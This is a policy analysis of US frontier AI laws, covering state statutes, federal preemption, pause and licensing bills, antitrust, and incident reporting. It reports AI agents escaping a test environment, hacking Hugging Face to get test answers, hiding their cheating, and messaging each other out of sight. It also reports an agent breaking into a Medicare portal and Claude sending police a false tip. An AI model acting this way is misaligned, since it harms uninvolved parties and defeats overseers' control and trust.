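| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| What developers publish | All: a report with each new model. Large: also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
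| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
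| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Large developers must also send each state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers. New York's final text dropped the whistleblower protection and audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

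Illinois goes furthest because it requires yearly third-party audits. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, can see unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed. The largest developers therefore apparently find the audits acceptable.

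In some ways, though, all three laws are weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Under these laws, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have injured anyone. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it under SB 53 only if its models had deceived the company in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk, or if the damage counted as a catastrophic risk coming true. Under the FRONTIER Act, losing control of the models would have been enough to require a report.

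The fines are also much smaller. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must publish model reports and report incidents, but the penalty sections do not apply to them. The company in the earlier example could owe $30 million under the FRONTIER Act for reporting stolen weights late, but the state laws would not require it to report the theft unless someone got hurt.

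### How far the laws conflict

Law firms have read the three statutes differently. DLA Piper (2026) calls them "very similar" apart from Illinois's audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) goes further, describing "essentially a national framework". But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

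The texts of the three laws mostly support the first view. They define a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Where they differ, a developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest, and no duty in one law appears to force a developer to break another. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

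Some duplication remains. A developer must report to an emergency agency in California, an office of the financial regulator in New York, and both an emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. New York requires a statement of ownership every two years and Illinois requires one every year, and both states charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format. These duplicate requirements are a minor nuisance for a company that spends billions on computing.

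The patchwork argument fits what state laws could become better than it fits the three laws today. New York's office may write rules that require further reports, and other states may pass laws that are much less similar to these three.

All three states have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York may let developers satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, although New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with federal law in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal law required equivalent independent audits. If Congress set strong enough minimum standards, much of the duplication could disappear without preemption.

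### A 24-hour deadline under a ceiling and under a floor

Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and one state requires a report within 24. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a developer's engineers confirm that a model has copied itself to an outside server, which counts as an incident under both laws.

Under a federal ceiling, the state could not enforce its deadline. The developer would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the federal office, and the state might not learn of the escape until federal officials told it. If state legislators thought three days was too long, they would have to persuade Congress to change the rule for the whole country.

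If the federal rule were a floor, both deadlines would apply. The developer would have to tell the state by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the federal office by Thursday. It would probably send both the same report on Tuesday, since it would have little reason to make federal officials wait for information it had already given a state. One state's rule would then have sped up reporting nationally. A looser state rule would not slow it down. If California kept its 15-day deadline, the developer would still have to report to the federal office by Thursday.

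Under the faster deadline, the report may be due before the engineers know how the model got out, and the people best able to write it are probably busy containing the model. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would solve most of this. Illinois already asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief description, and all three states accept amended reports.

A developer can follow both rules here because reporting early to one office does not prevent it from reporting to another. If federal law instead ordered the developer to keep the escape secret for a week, the developer could not obey both governments. Federal law would then prevail, even if it set only a floor, because the Constitution makes it supreme over conflicting state law.

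### From the 2025 moratorium to the December order

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money, but senators voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had just collapsed and even Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. But the bill could not be filibustered, so supporters needed only a simple majority, and they could not get one.

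Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that threatened them with lawsuits and a loss of federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Trump argued in the order that a patchwork of state rules holds back innovation, especially at start-ups. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one could restrain the states only if judges agreed with the administration or the states gave way.

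The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, to challenge state laws. In *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, Baker Botts expected it to work slowly, because the Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it, the Justice Department must then sue, and a judge must agree to block the law.

States kept legislating despite the threat. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June some states, including Illinois, were regulating AI more than before.

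### The June draft and its critics

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4 was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document quoted by Roll Call that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards but not stricter ones of their own.

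Americans for Responsible Innovation had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. He argued that state legislators had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. House Democrats also objected within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

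Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But Steinhauser said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and thought this one did not, because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

That is a sensible test, and the draft did better on it than Steinhauser suggested. On frontier safety, Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC* that the draft would have required audits twice a year and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. No state law is that strict. Many child safety and consumer laws concern the use of AI, so they would probably have survived. The draft failed the test more clearly on AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the draft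 would preempt that law, but did not list it among the laws the draft would federalize.

Development is also hard to separate from use. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and a company can comply only by retraining its model. The state would call this a rule about use, while the company could argue that it regulates development. Courts might take years to settle such cases, possibly longer than the three years the ban on stricter state rules would last.

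Carson's concern about the future is stronger than the complaint about existing laws. Less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, the attack on Hugging Face exposed the weakness in the law's definition of an incident. California can now amend that definition, but under the June draft it would have had to wait for Congress or for the three years to end.

### From the July bill to a federal floor

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in the July FRONTIER Act, which probably helped to win over Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. Trahan's revised November bill went further and would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Preemption is still possible, however, because the draft under negotiation in the Senate this autumn would have overridden state AI laws.

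The industry is still campaigning for a single set of AI rules. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as leading that campaign, which had been defeated in the Senate and in Connecticut.

### Lawsuits against state laws

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued at least twice over state AI laws. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, the training-data law. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

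The second suit challenged a Colorado law that requires AI developers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that the law was too vague, violated free speech and equal protection, and regulated companies outside Colorado. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, 2026, saying that such laws force AI models to "produce false results or promote ideological bias". Colorado's law was the only state law named in Trump's December order (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The state's attorney general reportedly agreed to a suspension before the law's June 30 start date (FindKnowDo, *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*), so the challengers seem to have won a delay without a final judgment.

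Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Two of these laws are not yet in force, and two of the companies best placed to sue supported the Illinois bill. A future challenger could reuse the free-speech argument xAI made against AB 2013, since these laws also require companies to publish information, but the early ruling in that case is mildly encouraging for the states.

The argument against states regulating other states' companies looks weaker. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on the treatment of pigs, even though farmers in other states produce most of the pork that Californians eat. The RAISE Act may be even safer from this argument, because it covers only models with some connection to New York.

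### What the states have done while Congress has stalled

Before signing the Illinois bill, Governor JB Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," the Daily Herald reported. If a federal limit on state rules had taken effect in 2025, as the moratorium's supporters wanted, developers might now have no binding duties on catastrophic risk.

New York also corrected a mistake in its AI law fairly quickly. When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and defined large developers by computing power. Legislators cut the fines, switched to a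 revenue test and aligned most of the text with California's law. Hochul signed the changes on March 27, 2026, nine months before the law takes effect (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

Congress has also learned from the states. Zweifel-Keegan observed that the June federal draft built on Illinois's requirement for outside audits. Some sceptics of heavier regulation accept the states' basic approach too. The American Enterprise Institute published both Lyons's attack on government vetting of models and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

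The experiment has not yet produced much evidence, however. California's first public summary of incident reports is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. Because the three laws are so alike, policymakers will also learn little from them about whether a quite different approach would work better. None of the laws lets officials test a model or block its release because it is dangerous, so they cannot replace a federal emergency power.

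### The case for one national rule

Developers sell the same models nationwide, and although they can file a different form in each state, they cannot easily train a different model for each one. If California required a model to refuse certain medical questions and Texas required it to answer them, the company would have to build separate versions or stop selling in one of the states. Even if state rules didn't conflict, companies would tend to follow the strictest large state's rules nationwide, so California's legislators would be making rules for people in other states who cannot vote them out.

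This is a good argument for national rules on how models behave. It is less convincing for reports and audits, which are easier to combine and make up most of what the three frontier laws require. The June draft therefore targeted the wrong laws. It would have overridden laws on development, where the main state laws largely agree, and kept laws on use, which are probably more likely to conflict. The cost to start-ups, which the December order stressed, is also a weak objection to the three frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to large developers.

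A federal floor also has to get past a likely filibuster and a president who has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Republicans may demand preemption in return for their votes. A temporary ceiling on frontier safety alone might be worth accepting if the federal law were at least as strict as the July FRONTIER Act, which has tougher fines than the state laws, a broader definition of incidents and an emergency power. Extending the ceiling to child safety and consumer protection would be a much worse deal, because the FRONTIER Act would not replace the state laws it displaced in those areas.

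## The case for licensing, pausing or banning the most advanced AI

Some lawmakers, campaign groups and AI researchers think disclosure rules and emergency orders would come too late. They want the government to hold back the most advanced AI until someone can show it is safe, but they disagree about how. Under licensing, a company would need permission for each model. A pause would temporarily stop everyone from developing more advanced models. A ban on superintelligence would have no fixed end date but would, in theory, still allow weaker systems.

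The main difference between licensing and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power is that licensing makes a company wait for approval, while the emergency power lets it go ahead unless officials intervene. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require this kind of approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to supporting it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous models by law. Anthropic's later draft bill, however, would make officials go to court first.

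### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. Their current bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require testing instead of licences. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme, which would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

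A developer would have to cooperate to release its model, but it could do so however badly the tests went. The department would report on the risks and recommend safeguards, but it could not reject the model, and the bill does not require the tests to finish before release.

The duty to take part would begin when a developer took steps to start training, so officials could examine a model that only the company was using. The ban on release would not apply at that stage, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from running the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face in July. But officials could have asked to test those models first.

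Licensing could come later, since within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post giving its author's own views, welcomes the bill partly because it would help the government keep up with a fast-changing technology. That is a good reason to start with testing, because officials would write better licence conditions after examining several models.

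### Sanders's ban and Slotkin's pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill on September 23 that combines all three demands. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

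The bill's definition of superintelligence is much too loose for penalties like these. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines it as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so a prosecutor could argue that an existing model meets the first test.

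Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is narrower. It covers only systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change themselves in ways that could escape human control, or that could easily be modified to do all three. Sanders and Casar would do better to borrow it.

In March Sanders had proposed a less direct measure with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would forbid the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Inspectors could easily see whether a company was obeying, but the company could keep training new models in its existing data centres.

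Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called in December for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that Slotkin compares AI to nuclear power and wants a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. Her plan also includes an oversight agency and an "AI Bill of Rights", according to McNamara (2026), in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*. Slotkin is generally seen as a moderate, so support for a pause has spread beyond the progressive wing of the party. On data centres, Sanders has also allied with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

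### The campaign groups

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised the best-known call for a pause. Its open letter of March 2023 asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but none did. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both texts in support of the Sanders bill.

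ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain, lobbies legislators directly. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would ban superintelligence for 20 years and require licences for some less capable general-purpose systems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, goes furthest. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 book that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That November its researchers published a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. This limit is a hundredth of the threshold in most American bills, and many models already in use exceed it.

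### Why supporters think only government can stop the race

The argument starts from the possibility of irreversible harm. Regulators usually learn from accidents, as NHTSA did with Waymo's cars, but that won't work if the first serious accident leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, warned at an event in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

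The July attack fits Christiano's worry on a small scale. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to a test and tried to hide their cheating. But OpenAI eventually discovered and stopped them, so the attack is much better evidence that models will break rules than that they could take over.

Other experts disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as ridiculous. Kapoor and colleagues, who favour resilience over controls on developers, don't assume that automating AI research will lead to superintelligence. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control were 5% to 10%, depending on the question's wording. These estimates are alarming, but they are guesses that predate most of today's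 models.

Supporters also argue that present methods cannot show that a model is safe. Tests can reveal dangerous behavior, but they cannot show that a model will always behave well. Even noticing an escape can be hard. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Lyons uses the same uncertainty to argue against government approval.

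Lyons's point is a problem for licensing. If no test can show that a model is safe, a licensing office would have to either reject every model, which amounts to a pause, or approve models on evidence it knew to be weak. People who fully accept this premise should therefore prefer a pause. Licensing makes more sense for people who think imperfect tests can still be used to distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

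Supporters of these measures also argue that competition prevents any one company from stopping. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains commercially by going ahead whatever the others do. In a joint statement in July, senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

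Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised to halt development if it became unsafe but have taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did pause training after the Hugging Face attack. But a company that can manage a short pause after an embarrassing incident would find it much harder to stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

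Supporters conclude that if no company can stop alone, the government has to stop all of them. The companies could also agree to slow down together, but American competition law makes such an agreement risky.

### Why companies say they cannot slow down together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products can break it. In 1969 carmakers settled a federal case over an alleged agreement to hold back pollution controls. Competitors can't easily defend such agreements on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

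On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to mediate safety talks between laboratories, or at least permit them through a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic had offered to do. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

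Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18 four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent paying customers nationwide and are seeking triple damages. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

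In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together how fast their products should improve. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. They would have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, rather than merely agreed with an essay, and that the slowdown made the plaintiffs' subscriptions worse. Lehane's statement is probably their best evidence because it confirms private contact, although the companies may have discussed safety measures rather than speed. Even a weak case could discourage such talks, because triple damages for millions of subscribers would be enormous.

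A letter from the Justice Department promising not to sue would not have prevented this lawsuit, because private plaintiffs can bring their own. Congress could prevent such suits by passing an exemption. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his 2023 reporting rule, may provide protection sooner. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but nobody has tested whether an AI slowdown would qualify.

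A mandatory pause would avoid most of the problem, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. It would also bind companies that did not want to join. But it would need a new statute. Nuala O'Connor, a governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism for a federal pause existed.

### Could the United States pause while China continues?

Opponents of a pause say it would give China the lead. Amodei partly agrees. He would accept a universal pause if it were verifiable and "truly global", but thinks China is unlikely to join. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, set a similar condition in January. Such conditions are reasonable, but they also let a company support a pause it never expects to have to follow.

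Amodei instead proposes to "pace the frontier in democracies with strong regulation" while slowing China down. The United States would control chip exports, protect its laboratories against theft and crack down on distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers.

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If the Americans stopped for six months, their lead would shrink to three months. If the restrictions halved China's speed, the same pause would leave them six months ahead. American companies could then also work at half speed indefinitely without losing any of their lead.

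The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real lead this precisely. But the restrictions could have a large effect, because computing power is the democracies' main advantage. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient in frontier AI and says democracies have a substantial lead. Chinese companies also learn by distilling American models, so an American pause would slow them a little even without new restrictions.

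Amodei's plan would help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors, so others should check its assumptions. It could also make a global pause harder to negotiate, because China would have less reason to trust a country that was trying to slow it down. Slotkin's proposal has the same problem, since it combines chip restrictions with an American pause. Sanders and Casar would pursue international agreements and export controls at the same time.

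### The verification problem

Any agreement with China would depend on each side being able to detect cheating by the other. Computing power is the most practical thing to monitor. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A developer would need about 29,000 of them to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days. Including cooling and other equipment, the chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellites, power companies and chip suppliers would probably detect a project of that size.

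But developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, after three years the same model would take about 1,100 chips and 1.5 megawatts. That could fit in an ordinary commercial building. A fixed limit would gradually stop working, so the parties would have to keep lowering it, restrict research into more efficient training methods, or both.

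MIRI's draft treaty would deal with this by restricting some research and requiring monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, so small unmonitored clusters would pose little danger. But inspectors would have to monitor many universities and ordinary businesses, which governments might refuse to allow even if they accepted the treaty's goal.

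Slotkin's comparison with nuclear technology is only partly helpful. Enriching uranium takes specialised plants, and enriched uranium can't be copied, whereas a stolen AI model can fit on a portable drive. Advanced chips are more like uranium because very few companies can make them.

Verification inside the United States would be easier, since the government could inspect data centres, demand records and protect employees who reported violations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have officials propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Even with such monitoring, a ban defined by what a model can do would be harder to enforce than a limit on computation, because it would depend on tests that supporters of a ban consider inadequate.

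### What a pause would cost

A pause could also delay medicines and other benefits. Suppose a one-year pause led to a million deaths that more advanced AI would have prevented. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points, or one in 8,200.

A reduction of one in 8,200 seems small compared with the survey's 5% to 10%, but the pause would have to reduce the risk rather than postpone it. If researchers learned nothing about controlling AI during a year's pause, a million lives would be lost for little gain. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small change in risk, and the same reasoning could justify halting almost any technology that someone thought might end the world.

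The benefits lost to a pause also depend on what the government stops. If a pause applied only to models more capable than today's, hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing ones, preserving many of the benefits. A pause should therefore come with money for safety research and a clear rule that existing models can stay in use. The loose definition in the Sanders–Casar bill leaves it unclear whether they could.

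### Who would control the licensing office?

An office that decides which models may exist would have great power over the industry, whatever constitutional limits the courts placed on it. The White House's informal licensing has already shown how little a company can do when officials give no reasons. The Sanders–Casar bill would give these decisions to a cabinet department whose head the president could dismiss.

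Large companies might also turn licensing to their advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process for generic drugs so costly that none could reach the market. Open models would be especially vulnerable to such costs, because their developers often earn little from them. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, argues more broadly that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

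Sanders replies that power is already too concentrated in "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" whom nobody elected. That is a good argument for public control, but only if the law limits officials' discretion.

A general pause would leave less room for favouritism than licensing because it would treat every company alike. But under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would last until the new department had rules and a process for reviewing models, so a president could prolong it by leaving the rules unfinished or end it by approving weak ones. Congress could limit both by setting an expiry date and requiring a vote to extend the pause.

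## Whether voluntary reporting tells the government what it needs to know

No federal law specifically requires developers to report AI incidents. California has the only state reporting requirement in force, and it covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. In 2026 the government therefore learned about incidents mainly from what companies and their victims chose to disclose. Emergency powers are of little use if officials do not know about the emergency. Even supporters of self-regulation expect standards to develop from experience, which requires someone to learn about accidents.

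| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Authorities told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | June 19 (Australian time) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 19, though a team saw early signs in late May | Unclear; White House monitoring by July 23 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
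| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July | Within about two months | About two months later | October |
| Claude takes other unintended actions on real websites | – | – | – | October 9 |
| 19 cases published by OpenAI | Mostly May and June | – | – | In stages, up to October 16 |

The dashes mark groups of cases with no single date.

### The Medicare portal

In June an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the Australian government submitted to parliament to reconstruct what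 followed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations on September 23 (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026) and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

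OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also apologises for the breach.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have removed only part of the 83-day delay between the breach and OpenAI's email. If OpenAI knew enough on August 12, its report would have been due on August 15, 26 days before it sent the email. But OpenAI had not noticed the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days, and only better monitoring can shorten that period.

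The report would also have gone to the US government rather than Australia's. The July bill requires developers to tell the US Commerce Department, and the text from the U.S. House of Representatives restricts access to officials with a specific need to know. The bill does not require anyone to warn the owner when a model breaks into a system, so Australia would have had to rely on American officials to pass the news on. Congress could easily fix this by requiring developers to notify the owner as well.

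The bill also might not have covered the breach. Nobody stole model weights, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so coverage would depend on whether OpenAI had lost control of the model. OpenAI had given the agent its task and could argue that it could have stopped the agent at any time. The bill is probably best read as treating an agent that hacks a foreign government on its own initiative as out of control, but a company's lawyers might not reach that conclusion within 72 hours.

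### Hugging Face

The July attack is a much clearer case, because the models escaped a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish without human direction.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents attacked between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's first security alert to July 19 and its discovery of the link to Hugging Face to July 20. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21, about ten days after the main intrusion (Tom's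 Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

Counted from the alert, OpenAI took two days, which is within a 72-hour limit. It is less clear when federal officials first heard. Forlini could not establish whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI. According to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23.

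The more serious delay came earlier, after one of OpenAI's teams saw in late May that agents were leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after agent activity caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not understand what the team had seen in May, so they repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

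If the events of late May counted as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by early June, about five weeks before the attack. Even if a new federal office had filed the report without acting on it, someone senior at OpenAI would have had to decide whether to report the incident and then sign off on an account of it. The July response might have gone differently if that person had been involved. This benefit of mandatory reporting does not depend on how quickly or skilfully officials respond.

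The bill leaves two doubts about a case like this. It does not define loss of control, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) repeats the phrase without explaining it. The deadline runs from when the developer has enough information to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, but the bill does not specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer may understand an event weeks before the legal department hears of it. Trahan's November revision, which would add near misses, should resolve much of the first doubt but not necessarily the second.

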